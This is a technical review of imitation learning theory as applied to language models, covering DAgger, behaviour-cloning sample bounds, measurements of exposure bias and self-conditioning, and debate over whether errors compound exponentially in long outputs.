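Suppose a student solving a maths problem writes "17 × 6 = 112". A competent teacher who takes over can correct the product to 102 and still reach the right final answer. If only the final answer counts, the slip does little harm beyond a small risk that the teacher misses it. Now suppose the prompt asks for a paragraph that never uses the letter "e", and the student begins with "The". No continuation can satisfy the request, so even a perfect teacher would lose the full reward. Duisterhof and colleagues make the same contrast with walking, where a misstep does little harm on a flat field but may be fatal on a narrow mountain ridge, even if the walker missteps equally often in both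 places.

In text, an end-of-sequence token can almost never be undone. If the student produces it before giving an answer, the teacher cannot continue. Because μ is a maximum over all actions, this one token can push μ close to R in any task that rewards a final answer. Unlike the bound, the lemma averages over the actions the student takes, so a disastrous token that the student almost never produces adds very little to the loss.

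The reward also determines how much recovering from errors can improve the bound. If every token carries reward, μ can range from about 1 to H, and a low value improves the bound by a factor of up to H. If only the final answer counts, R is 1 and μ cannot exceed 1. The online bound then improves on the offline one only if even the worst single error leaves most of the reward intact.

### DAgger and its guarantee

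To use the bound with μ, the student needs a low error rate on its own states. An early method, forward training, trains a separate policy for each step. The policy for step 50 learns from the teacher's actions in the states that the first 49 trained policies lead to, so it meets the same kind of state in training as in use. For a 1,000-token response this would take 1,000 policies trained one after another. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", trains a single policy instead. Ross and colleagues define it as follows:

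1. Record some of the teacher's episodes and train a first student on them by behaviour cloning.
2. Run the current student and record every state it visits. Optionally, let the teacher choose some of the actions in early rounds, when the student is still poor.
3. Ask the teacher which action it would take in each of those states. These answers become training labels, but nobody carries them out.
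4. Add the new pairs of states and actions to all the earlier ones, and train a new student on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds, then keep the student that does best on a validation test.

Each round of this loop trains the student on states that the previous student visited, but the new student behaves differently and may visit others. In principle, the loop might never converge.

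No-regret learning is the tool that Ross and colleagues use to rule this out. In this setting, a learner chooses a policy πᵢ in each round i, and only afterwards finds out the loss function ℓᵢ for that round. Its average regret after N rounds is

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min over π of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π),

the gap between its own average loss and that of the best single policy in hindsight. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret shrinks to zero as N grows, whatever the sequence of losses. For DAgger, ℓᵢ(π) is the rate at which π disagrees with the teacher on the states visited in round i. If the student alone generated those states, ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is its error rate on its own states, which is the quantity the bound needs.

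Retraining on all the data so far means choosing the policy that would have done best over all rounds so far. This strategy, called "follow the leader", has no regret if the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). Duisterhof and colleagues explain that the policy settles down as data accumulates. After 100 rounds of equal size, a new round adds only about 1% to the data, so the policy changes little and the next states it visits resemble those it has already trained on.

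Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. The students' average error on their own states is at most ε_N plus the regret. At least one student must do as well as the average, and the performance difference lemma turns its error rate into a loss in return:

expected loss ≤ μ × H × ε_N + a constant,

after a number of rounds of order μH, ignoring logarithmic factors. The student that meets the guarantee need not be the last one, which is why step 5 includes a validation test.

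Two conditions limit this result. The error ε_N covers all the states the students reached, which may be harder than the teacher's own. According to Bagnell, either some student imitates the teacher well over the whole episode, or the combined prediction problem has become too hard for the student's policy class. The proof also needs a no-regret learner, and a neural network's training loss is not convex in its weights. Bagnell noted that formal results covered simpler models such as linear predictors, although DAgger also seemed to work well with more complex models.

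Ross and colleagues showed the benefit with one of those simpler models, a linear controller that steered a kart in a driving game from small screen images. The track floats in space and has no barriers. Training on more laps by a human driver did not reduce the number of falls. Bagnell puts the rate for this approach at three to four failures per lap, and rules out overfitting because the controller predicted the driver's steering about as well on new images as on its training images. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each, far fewer rounds than a literal reading of the theory would suggest for so many steering decisions. The game suits DAgger because a driver near the edge can usually steer back and the human could label any image. Song and Zheng note that for language models, how reliable the teacher is on the student's text and how well the student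 can learn from it remain open questions.

### Does offline learning have to fail?

The quadratic bound takes the student's error rate ε as given, regardless of how it arose. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning has zero loss on Ross and Bagnell's three-state example after one recorded episode, because that episode shows the right action in the start state. The example proves that a student with a low error rate can do very badly, but not that training on demonstrations will produce such a student.

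To compare offline and online learning fairly, we need to count demonstrations. Foster and colleagues do this for a deterministic teacher and a finite policy class of size |Π| that includes the teacher. After n episodes, behaviour cloning that minimises the number of disagreements with the teacher has an error rate of order log|Π|/n, so its loss is at most of order RH log|Π|/n. The corresponding bound for DAgger is μH log|Π|/n. With a reward on every step and μ near 1, DAgger's bound is better by a factor of H. The behaviour cloning bound is tight only for that algorithm with that loss, so a different offline method could do better. Foster and colleagues remove the gap, under suitable conditions, by using the logarithmic loss instead.

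A stronger kind of result is a lower bound that applies to every algorithm. Rajaraman and colleagues prove one for students that learn a separate table entry for each state, so that nothing learned in one state carries over to another. With |𝒮| states and N episodes, there is a process on which the loss is at least order |𝒮|H²/N. The student eventually reaches a state missing from its data, so it has no record of the teacher's action there or of where each action leads. The bound also holds for a student that can query the teacher as it acts, so in the worst case DAgger cannot beat behaviour cloning. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) cites earlier proofs that online methods can need far fewer samples when the student can easily recover from errors, meaning that μ is much smaller than H.

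The table result also fits text poorly. A language model has to generalise, since almost every state in a long response is new to it. The state that each action leads to is also known exactly. When the transitions are known and the teacher is deterministic, Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm that lowers the H² in the bound to H^1.5 or less. It copies the teacher in every recorded state, and in other states it chooses actions that keep the student's distribution of states close to the teacher's.

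Offline learning provably fails under some assumptions. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) considers a student that can represent the teacher's Q function but may be unable to represent the teacher's policy directly. An online method can learn efficiently here, while any offline method may need a number of demonstrations that grows with the number of states. This happens even in two-step episodes, so the cause is the limit on what the student can represent, not errors building up over a long output.

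## Do language models drift on their own mistakes?

Language models drift on their own mistakes, but the measured effect ranges from about 1% to a sharp fall in accuracy, depending on the model, the task and the length of the text. Researchers measure drift by comparing how well a model continues its own text with how well it continues correct text. If errors compound, the gap should widen as the text gets longer.

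### Early measurements on small models

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) compared a student, the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters), with a teacher, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The student continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512. At each position, the researchers measured the forward KL between the two models' next-token probabilities, both on reference text and on text the student had written. The error on reference text is the baseline, because without drift the student would make the same average error on its own text. The paper reports how far the total error rose above that baseline.

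| How the student chose tokens | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 70% | 0.81 |
| Most probable token each time | 61% | 0.90 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |

Human text scored 0.03 on the same measure of repetition. The floor for total error after l tokens is εl, where ε is the average error on reference text. The excess, as a fraction of that floor, grew roughly in proportion to length, so the total was about εl(1 + cl). Arora and colleagues took this quadratic curve as confirmation of the quadratic growth that imitation theory allows. But c was so small that, with plain sampling, the total at 512 tokens was 1.4 times the floor, whereas the theoretical worst case is 512 times.

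The two highest figures also partly reflect how the student chose its tokens. Training fits the student's probabilities, so a student that always takes the most probable token follows a different policy from the one it learned. Still, the ordinary training loss correlated only weakly with the error per token on the student's own text (0.40), though it correlated almost perfectly with the error on reference text (0.9997).

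*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found little evidence of such drift. The researchers gave a model trained on Wikipedia a prefix of 20 to 60 words, taken either from a real article or from the model's own output, and scored the next 20 words. Real prefixes improved the scores by 1% at most, and the gain did not grow with longer prefixes. Human raters also judged the quality of the continuations before seeing the prefixes. With 20-word prefixes, they gave the continuations 3.74 out of 5 when the prefix was real and 3.72 when it was the model's own.

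In a second test, He and colleagues trained a small student model on text from a larger teacher model, so that they knew the correct probabilities for every next word. The student's error was 1–3% higher on its own prefixes than on the teacher's. When they shuffled the words of the teacher's prefixes, the error rose by almost 90%, but it fell again once the student had written some text after them, an effect they called self-recovery.

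The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. If excess error grows in proportion to length, 39% at 512 tokens corresponds to about 5% over the first 60. He and colleagues also used plain sampling, which avoids the worst of the repetition, and distance measures that are bounded, unlike KL. Their second test compares errors as a ratio, and their student did poorly even on the teacher's text, so modest drift would barely change the ratio. Together, they suggest that small models drifted slowly when sampling and much faster when they always chose the most likely continuation.

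### Planting errors in a model's history

Neither study checked whether the model completed a task correctly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a task simple enough to score at every step. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words values between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives a word, adds its value to a running total and reports the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. A turn counts as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an earlier error is not automatically counted again.

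Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. The drop in accuracy could have happened because long inputs are harder to process or because the model was reacting to its earlier errors. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong.

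When the history was fully correct, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history increased, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this the self-conditioning effect. The experiment shows that errors in the history cause further errors, though a good model would seldom produce a history as bad as the worst ones they planted.

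Self-conditioning may be partly a result of successful imitation. A document with several arithmetic mistakes is more likely than average to contain another, so a model that predicts documents well should assign a higher probability to further mistakes after seeing some. Sinha and colleagues make a similar point when they compare the effect to learning from examples in a prompt. This explanation would also fit their finding that larger models are no less prone to self-conditioning. If the teacher is the whole body of training text, it may also follow mistakes with more mistakes. This complicates the usual account of exposure bias, in which the student errs because it never saw the states its mistakes lead to during training.

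Reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, behaved differently. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning had trained these models to succeed at tasks rather than to continue text plausibly, and the working from earlier turns was removed from the input, so the models reasoned afresh at each turn. Removing old turns also helped models without thinking, which supports the second reason but does not rule out the first. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals was less effective. The checks took up space in the input, and thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

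Writing out their working also let models complete longer tasks in a single turn. Without it, even the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six values. Among the models that wrote out their working, GPT-5 added 2,176 values with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet added 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent and equally likely at each step, its error rate would be about 0.01% per addition.

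### Mistakes that persist in an agent's work

An agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, can leave mistakes in files and notes as well as in its text. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that omit a filter from an early database query and then build on the faulty table as if it were correct. Clearing the conversation history would not remove such an error.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in annotated records of failed agent runs. They estimated that 20% of failures resembled it on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on a simulation of household tasks. These figures are rough because they come from reading descriptions of why each run failed.

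How well agents recover from mistakes depends on how they choose actions. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that chose one step at a time rarely succeeded after an early error, even in environments with no randomness. Agents that looked ahead and compared whole sequences of actions recovered consistently, regardless of when the first error occurred. In *World Model Science* (2026), the size of the largest cascade of errors grew from 7 to 490 as tasks became longer. Cascade sizes had a long tail but remained bounded.

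### Must accuracy decay exponentially?

A popular argument holds that errors make long outputs hopeless for any model that writes one token after another. It is associated with Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he repeated that such models "are doomed" in a 2025 seminar, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. Then

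probability that an answer of n tokens is correct = (1 − e)ⁿ.

This halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1%, and about every 700 if e is 0.1%. LeCun accepts that training can reduce e, but not that it can remove the problem. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never corrects them.

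**Repair.** If only the final answer counts, a model can usually still correct a slip, so the outcome depends on how often it does. Miranda proposes treating the text as either on track or off track, with a chance of moving back on track at each step. If the chance of going off track is 0.001 per token and the chance of returning is 0.01, the text is on track with probability 0.91 after both 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. Without repair, the probability would be 0.37 after 1,000 tokens and almost zero after 10,000.

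Models do repair their own errors. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a model working through a problem can write a wrong estimate and then correct it. But *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, reports that models asked to correct their reasoning with no external check often fail to improve it and sometimes make it worse. It also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer errors but deeper ones, which are harder for them to find. An agent that can run its code and read the error message is better able to correct its mistakes.

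**Independence.** Sinha and colleagues' experiment shows that errors are not independent, and so does a simpler result in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024). The last digit of an answer could be worked out without the other digits, yet models predicted it more accurately after correct digits than after wrong ones. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

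Dependence between errors does not necessarily make long outputs worse. Suppose a model averages one error per 1,000-token answer. If errors are independent, about 37% of answers contain none. If they come in clusters of ten, there is on average one cluster per ten answers, and about 90% of answers contain no errors. Self-conditioning is harmful because it adds errors rather than just gathering the same number into fewer answers.

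**A constant rate.** Some tokens are much riskier than others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. They propose a formula with two error rates, one for k "key" tokens and a much lower one for the rest:

probability correct ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

This alone does not prevent exponential decay. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, k grows in proportion to n and accuracy still decays exponentially, though more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues get a slower decline by assuming that k grows more slowly than n, or stops growing once the main decisions have been made. This assumption is plausible for a long report built on a few choices, but less so for a long sum, where every step matters. They have not fitted the formula to data.

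A more practical test is how long a task models can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task by how long it takes a person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a model writes a million tokens during such a task and succeeds half the time, then by the formula, e must be below one in a million.

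That result is compatible with LeCun's formula, since e could have become very small. The pattern across task lengths is harder to reconcile with it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. If the number of risky steps grew in proportion to human time, a model that succeeded on 90% of the shorter tasks would succeed on only 21% of the longer ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. So longer tasks are often harder, but token count and a fixed error rate do not explain how much harder.

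### Unstable outputs from noisy training

Some instability comes from the training algorithm rather than the data. Neural networks learn from small random batches of examples, so each update to the weights contains noise. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) studied how this noise affects a simulated two-legged walker trained by behaviour cloning. They made imitation as easy as possible, with a deterministic teacher, a student that could represent the teacher's policy, and plenty of demonstrations. The loss fell smoothly, but the walker's return over 1,000 steps swung widely, even from one update to the next. The swings continued even with unlimited fresh demonstrations.

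A small change in the weights slightly alters every action, and the walker's movements can amplify those changes until it falls. The loss hardly registers this because it scores one action at a time in states the teacher visited. Larger batches and smaller updates reduced the swings but made training slower or more expensive. The best remedy was to keep a running average of the weights:

new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × current weights,

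where γ is a small number. The noise in successive updates then largely cancels out. For one transformer, the type of network used in language models, the return varied by 0.56 during the middle half of training, on a scale where 1 is about the teacher's return. With averaged weights it varied by 0.10, although the final loss was the same.

Block and colleagues then trained a 270-million-parameter language model on simple children's stories. They took versions of the model one update apart, gave them the same story openings, and had each version always choose the most probable token. The versions wrote different continuations for 89% of openings early in training and 53% late. With averaged weights, the figures were 5% and 1%.

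Block and colleagues did not systematically assess the quality of the stories, and one changed word can send a story in a new direction without making it worse. Averaged weights also move less between updates, so some of the extra agreement is automatic. The improvement in next-token prediction was smaller. The best model with averaging had a perplexity of 2.21, compared with 2.31 without it. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.) Training noise can severely reduce a walker's return, but its effect on the quality of long text is largely unmeasured.

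### Separating drift from difficulty

A model's accuracy can also fall over a long task because the later steps are harder. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) writes the two causes as separate terms:

error rate at step t ≈ error rate with a correct history + c × (sum of the error rates at earlier steps).

The first term is the difficulty of the step and the second is drift. If every step has a 0.1% error rate with a correct history and c is 0.01, drift raises the rate to about 0.27% by step 100. But the same rise could occur with c = 0 if the steps became harder, so researchers cannot identify the cause from a falling accuracy curve. To do that, they have to change the history while keeping the step the same, as Sinha and colleagues did.

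Their results isolate drift most clearly. Every addition is about equally hard, and the largest models were nearly perfect with a correct history, so the extra errors after a bad history come from its difference from a correct one (distribution shift). In current reasoning models, difficulty probably matters more than drift. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on individual decisions taken from long tasks and found that accuracy fell as the consequences of a decision took longer to appear. Raising the reasoning effort from lowest to highest barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy (−0.2 points). Newsroom America likewise reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful. Removing mistakes from a model's history would not help with a decision it gets wrong even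 from a correct starting point.

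## Can a fixed set of demonstrations be enough?

In theory, a fixed set of demonstrations can be enough, even for very long outputs. Foster and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations a student needs does not have to grow with the horizon, which is the length of the output. Their result requires the log loss (the usual next-token loss), a teacher that the student's model class can represent, and a limit on the total reward per episode. The result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead worked out how rare errors become after n demonstrations, and they counted errors per episode.

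### The guarantee

Suppose the teacher T is deterministic and belongs to the student's policy class Π. A student S that minimises the log loss on n recorded episodes then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(T) − J(S) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

- J(T) − J(S) is the expected return the student loses relative to the teacher.
- R is the largest possible return of an episode.
- |Π| is the number of policies in the student's class. Because of the logarithm, squaring this number less than doubles the bound.
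- δ is the allowed chance that the demonstrations happen to be misleading and the guarantee fails.
- n is the number of complete episodes, not the number of tokens.

The horizon H does not appear in this bound. Take R = 1, a million policies and δ = 0.05. Then log(2 × 1,000,000/0.05) is about 17.5, and eight times that is about 140. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.01, the student needs 140/0.01, or about 14,000 demonstrations, whether H is 100 or 10,000. With a trillion policies, it would need about 25,000.

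The theorem shows only that the student doesn't need more demonstrations when they are longer. Longer demonstrations still take more work to produce. In the example, 14,000 demonstrations contain 1.4 million tokens if H is 100 and 140 million if H is 10,000.

If every token can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = H and the bound grows linearly with H, not quadratically as in the older analysis. It then has the same order as DAgger's bound with μ = 1.

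### Why the errors do not multiply

The proof uses ρ, the probability that the student and teacher disagree at least once in an episode. One policy runs the episode, the other chooses an action in every state along the way, and they count as disagreeing if any of their choices differ. As in the classical proof, the expected loss is at most Rρ. The classical proof bounds ρ by adding up the error rates of all H steps, whereas Foster and colleagues bound it directly with a three-part argument.

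**Maximum likelihood brings the student close to the teacher over whole episodes.** Minimising the log loss is maximum likelihood, and the teacher's policy is in the class, so a wrong policy can win only by making the recorded episodes at least as probable as the teacher's policy does. Let D be the squared Hellinger distance between a wrong policy and the teacher. For an episode drawn from the teacher, the average of

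√(probability under the wrong policy / probability under the teacher)

is exactly 1 − D/2. Over n independent episodes these ratios multiply, and the average of the product is (1 − D/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD/2). The wrong policy wins only if the product is at least 1. A non-negative quantity with a small average is rarely that large, so the chance of this is also at most e^(−nD/2).

With n = 14,000 and D = 0.0025, that chance is about one in 40 million. Even if all million policies were at least that far from the teacher, the chance that any of them wins would be at most 2.5%. In general, D is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of tokens does not affect this calculation, because each episode counts as one draw.

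**A small Hellinger distance makes any disagreement unlikely.** A deterministic teacher has one response to each prompt. If the student gives that response probability p, then ρ = 1 − p and D = 2 − 2√p. ρ is never larger than D, and both are about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Foster and colleagues also allow random transitions, and prove that ρ is at most 4D in that general case. Combining this with the bound on D gives the factor of 8 in the theorem.

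**The chance that the two policies disagree at some point in an episode is the same whichever one runs it.** They agree throughout a particular episode only if both choose its action at every step. The probability of this is the product of T(a | s) × S(a | s) over the steps, times the transition probabilities, and swapping the policies T and S does not change it.

Error rates per step do not have this symmetry. Suppose a student gets the first of 1,000 tokens wrong with probability 0.01. It copies the teacher perfectly after a correct first token and writes nonsense after a wrong one. Its average error rate is 0.00001 on the teacher's text but 0.01 on its own, a thousand times higher, while ρ is 0.01 in both cases. Errors may cascade after the first disagreement, but this can't raise ρ, and the bound already assumes that the student loses the entire return once it disagrees.

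The older analysis has an extra factor of H because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. After n demonstrations, the error rate per step can be as high as order log|Π|/n if the errors bunch together, as when a student is wrong at every step of a rare kind of episode. Converting that rate into a loss adds a factor of H only if the errors are spread out, about one per affected episode. But spread-out errors would affect many more episodes, so the demonstrations would have exposed them.

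The theorem focuses on log loss, but Foster and colleagues show that a loss that counts disagreements with the teacher gives a similar guarantee if every policy in the class is deterministic and training removes every disagreement on the data. Log loss has the advantage when training is imperfect or the teacher is random.

### Applying the theorem to a neural network

The figure of 14,000 is only illustrative for a neural network. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has up to 2^(16 billion) settings. For that number, the formula gives almost nine trillion demonstrations for a loss of 0.01. This count greatly overstates the number of meaningfully different policies, since many settings give nearly the same probabilities.

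For infinite classes, Foster and colleagues replace |Π| with a covering number, the smallest number of policies needed so that every policy in the class is close to at least one of them. Two policies are close if their log-probabilities differ by at most ε/H on any action. The error bound then depends on H again, because tiny differences per token add up over a long response. The effect is small for simple classes. For example, the bound grows only with the logarithm of H for policies that apply a softmax to a linear function of d parameters. For more flexible classes, it can grow as a power of H. Foster and colleagues leave open which measure of complexity is right for arbitrary policy classes, including neural networks.

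Training also rarely finds the exact minimum of the loss. If the average loss per episode is ε above the minimum, the bound increases by order Rε, again with no explicit H. But this loss is summed over all the tokens, so if training stops at a fixed excess per token, ε grows with length and so does the bound. This may help explain why the simulated walker in Block and colleagues' experiments was unstable despite a deterministic, realizable teacher and plentiful demonstrations.

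Foster and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. They expect that if errors grow in practice, it is because the architecture, data or optimisation makes the teacher's distribution hard to learn, not because next-token prediction is fundamentally limited. This responds directly to LeCun's argument, but the question then becomes how well training can fit whole responses.

### One set of parameters for every step

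The bound is independent of H only if log|Π| does not grow with H. This depends on whether the same parameters determine the student's actions at every step, which is called parameter sharing. A transformer shares parameters because it applies the same weights at every position in the text.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules for choosing a token and the responses are 1,000 tokens long. If a policy must use the same rule at every position, the class contains 1,000 policies. With R = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 8,500 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 0.01. If a policy can use a different rule at each position, the class contains 1,000^1,000 policies, and the same guarantee requires about 5.5 million demonstrations.

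The table compares the bounds for a deterministic teacher and m candidate rules, omitting constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The DAgger column is for a version that also uses the log loss.

| Policy class | Behaviour cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all steps | R log m / n | μH log m / n |
| A separate rule for each step | RH log m / n | μH log m / n |

With a reward on every step and μ near 1, the two methods perform equally well when the steps share a rule, but DAgger is better by a factor of H when they do not. This explains why earlier work found a large gap between online and offline learning. Rajaraman and colleagues proved their lower bound of order |𝒮|H²/N for tables with separate entries for every step, so the policy class grows with the horizon. Foster and colleagues point out that almost all practical imitation learning shares parameters across steps.

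### Teachers that choose at random

A language model usually samples its tokens, so a deterministic teacher is a special case. The measure ρ no longer works for a random teacher, because two identical policies will often draw different tokens. Foster and colleagues use a different argument, based on the performance difference lemma, and obtain a bound of order

√(σ² log(|Π|/δ) / n) + R log(n) × log(|Π|/δ) / n.

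Here σ² measures how much the teacher's return depends on its random choices. For text, it is the variance of the return among the teacher's responses to one prompt, averaged over prompts. It is at most R², so if R = 1 the bound still does not depend explicitly on H.

The first term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. If the teacher answers each question correctly half the time, σ² is 0.25. With a million policies, δ = 0.05 and the constants in the theorem, the first term alone then takes about 500,000 demonstrations to fall to 0.01. For a teacher that is right 98% of the time on every question, it takes about 40,000. If the teacher is always right but words its answers in many ways, σ² is zero and the first term disappears.

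The slower rate reflects sampling error. One demonstration reveals a deterministic teacher's answer to a question, but distinguishing a stochastic teacher's success rate of 50% from 49% takes many samples. For text, no offline algorithm can avoid this. For any teacher and reward, Foster and colleagues construct a second policy whose expected return differs from the teacher's by order √(σ²/n), but which n demonstrations cannot reliably distinguish from the teacher.

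If every token carries a reward, the variance can be as large as H², so keeping the loss below a fixed number of units can again take order H² demonstrations, even if the class has only two policies. The growth is linear if no single action can raise or lower the teacher's expected return by more than a fixed amount. This condition is stricter than recoverability, which limits only how much an action can lower the return.

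### Lower bounds for online learners

An online student can ask the teacher about the states it reaches. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, it still needs as many episodes as a student that learns from a fixed set of demonstrations, even if it can recover from any error at once. Their example has two states, which we can describe as two kinds of prompt.

Suppose a rare type of prompt appears with probability 1/(56n). Two candidate teachers respond identically to common prompts, but on rare prompts one always writes "a" and the other always writes "b". The student gets a reward of 1 for each token that matches the true teacher's on a rare prompt, and no reward on common prompts. With 98% probability, no rare prompt appears in n episodes. The student then has to guess which teacher is the true one, and if it guesses wrong, it loses H units of reward whenever a rare prompt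 appears later. Its expected loss is of order H/n, which matches the order of the upper bound for behaviour cloning.

Asking the teacher does not help here, because nothing the student writes can turn a common prompt into a rare one. The loss comes from missing information about the teacher, not from accumulated errors. For random teachers, Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to online learning. Both results rule out a general advantage for online learning, but it can still do better on particular problems.

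How we count labels also matters. Foster and colleagues count episodes, and they get almost the same lower bound when they count only the episodes in which the student queries the teacher. However, an episode with one query then counts as much as an episode with a thousand. In the two-prompt example, one label on a rare prompt is as informative as labels on all H of its tokens.

*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) instead counts each labelled state. By this measure, a version of DAgger that requests one label per round provably beats behaviour cloning when errors are easy to recover from. In one constructed example, starting with some offline demonstrations reduces the labelling cost much further. Experiments on simulated robot control agreed with the theory as long as an interactive label did not cost too much more than an offline one. The lower bounds are therefore most relevant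 when the main expense is whole episodes rather than individual labels.

### What happened in experiments

Foster and colleagues tested behaviour cloning on four tasks while varying the horizon and the number of demonstrations. Each student started from new random weights but had the same network design as its teacher, so every problem was realizable. They scaled the rewards so that the teacher's average return was at most 1 at every horizon.

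| Task | What the student has to do | Effect of a longer horizon on the loss in return |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Make a simulated two-legged figure walk | Little or none |
| Beamrider | Play an Atari shooting game | Slightly lower |
| Car | Steer around obstacles on a grid to reach a goal | Slightly higher |
| Dyck | Complete a string of brackets correctly | Higher |

The Walker2d and Beamrider tasks come closest to changing the horizon alone, since it ranged from 50 to 500 steps while the teacher stayed the same. Foster and colleagues suggest that performance in Beamrider improved because longer episodes contain more examples of states and actions. This improvement is consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper limit on the loss.

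Walker2d is a less direct test of the theorem than it appears, because its actions are continuous numbers. A student will almost never match them exactly, so the chance of at least one disagreement is close to 1. The flat result agrees with the theorem's prediction, but it must also depend on small differences in movement having little effect on the walker's performance.

The bracket task is the closest of the four to language modelling. In a Dyck string, every bracket closes in the right order, so "([()]){}" is valid and "([)]" is not. The teacher was a small transformer trained to finish partial strings that needed exactly H more symbols, and a student received a return of 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. With the number of demonstrations fixed, students lost more return as H increased, even though the transformer shared its parameters across steps.

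Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming harder. A longer string can require the model to track more open brackets, so the teacher's policy is more complex and the student needs a larger class to represent it. In the theorem, this appears as a larger |Π| or a larger Hellinger distance after the same number of demonstrations. As a rough measure of complexity, they used the logarithm of the product of the norms (overall sizes) of the teacher's weight matrices. This measure grew with H on Dyck and much less on Car, in line with the losses on the two tasks. The comparison is suggestive, but the size of a network's weights is only a proxy for how hard its policy is to learn, and the experiment did not vary difficulty and length separately.

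The Dyck result shows that horizon independence may mean little for real text. Longer responses often require harder reasoning, and the theorem does not imply that harder policies are as easy to copy. For responses from actual language models, Zhang and colleagues found that SFT matched a realizable teacher and on-policy distillation brought no further gain.

Foster and colleagues also followed a single training run on Walker2d with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps each. Their estimate of the Hellinger distance and the log loss on held-out episodes both tracked the student's return well. When they trained with squared error instead, some versions of the student had almost the same held-out loss but very different returns. The two losses still led to similar final performance on Walker2d and Car, so the experiments do not show a practical advantage for the log loss there.

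### When interaction does help

The paper gives three exceptions, in which interaction helps through representation, value feedback or exploration. All three examples are artificial, and two last only two steps, so interaction does not need a long horizon to be useful. Sriraman and colleagues consider another exception, noisy feedback from the teacher.

**Representation.** Sometimes a teacher's usual behaviour is hard to copy but its way of recovering from mistakes is simple. In the paper's example, the student first chooses one of N actions, half of which are good. The teacher picks at random among the good ones. After a good first action, any second action earns the reward, but after a bad one, only one of two actions does, and the teacher knows which.

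The demonstrations never show this second state, so an offline student has to learn which first actions are good, and that takes a number of demonstrations proportional to N. An online student can choose its first action at random. It soon lands in the bad state, sees how the teacher recovers, and earns the full reward from then on. After ten episodes, the chance that it has not seen the bad state is about one in a thousand.

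The lower bound in this example applies only to students whose final policy, like the teacher's, chooses uniformly among half of the actions. A student that repeated the first action from one demonstration would always earn the reward. Foster and colleagues expect a more complicated example to cover such students too.

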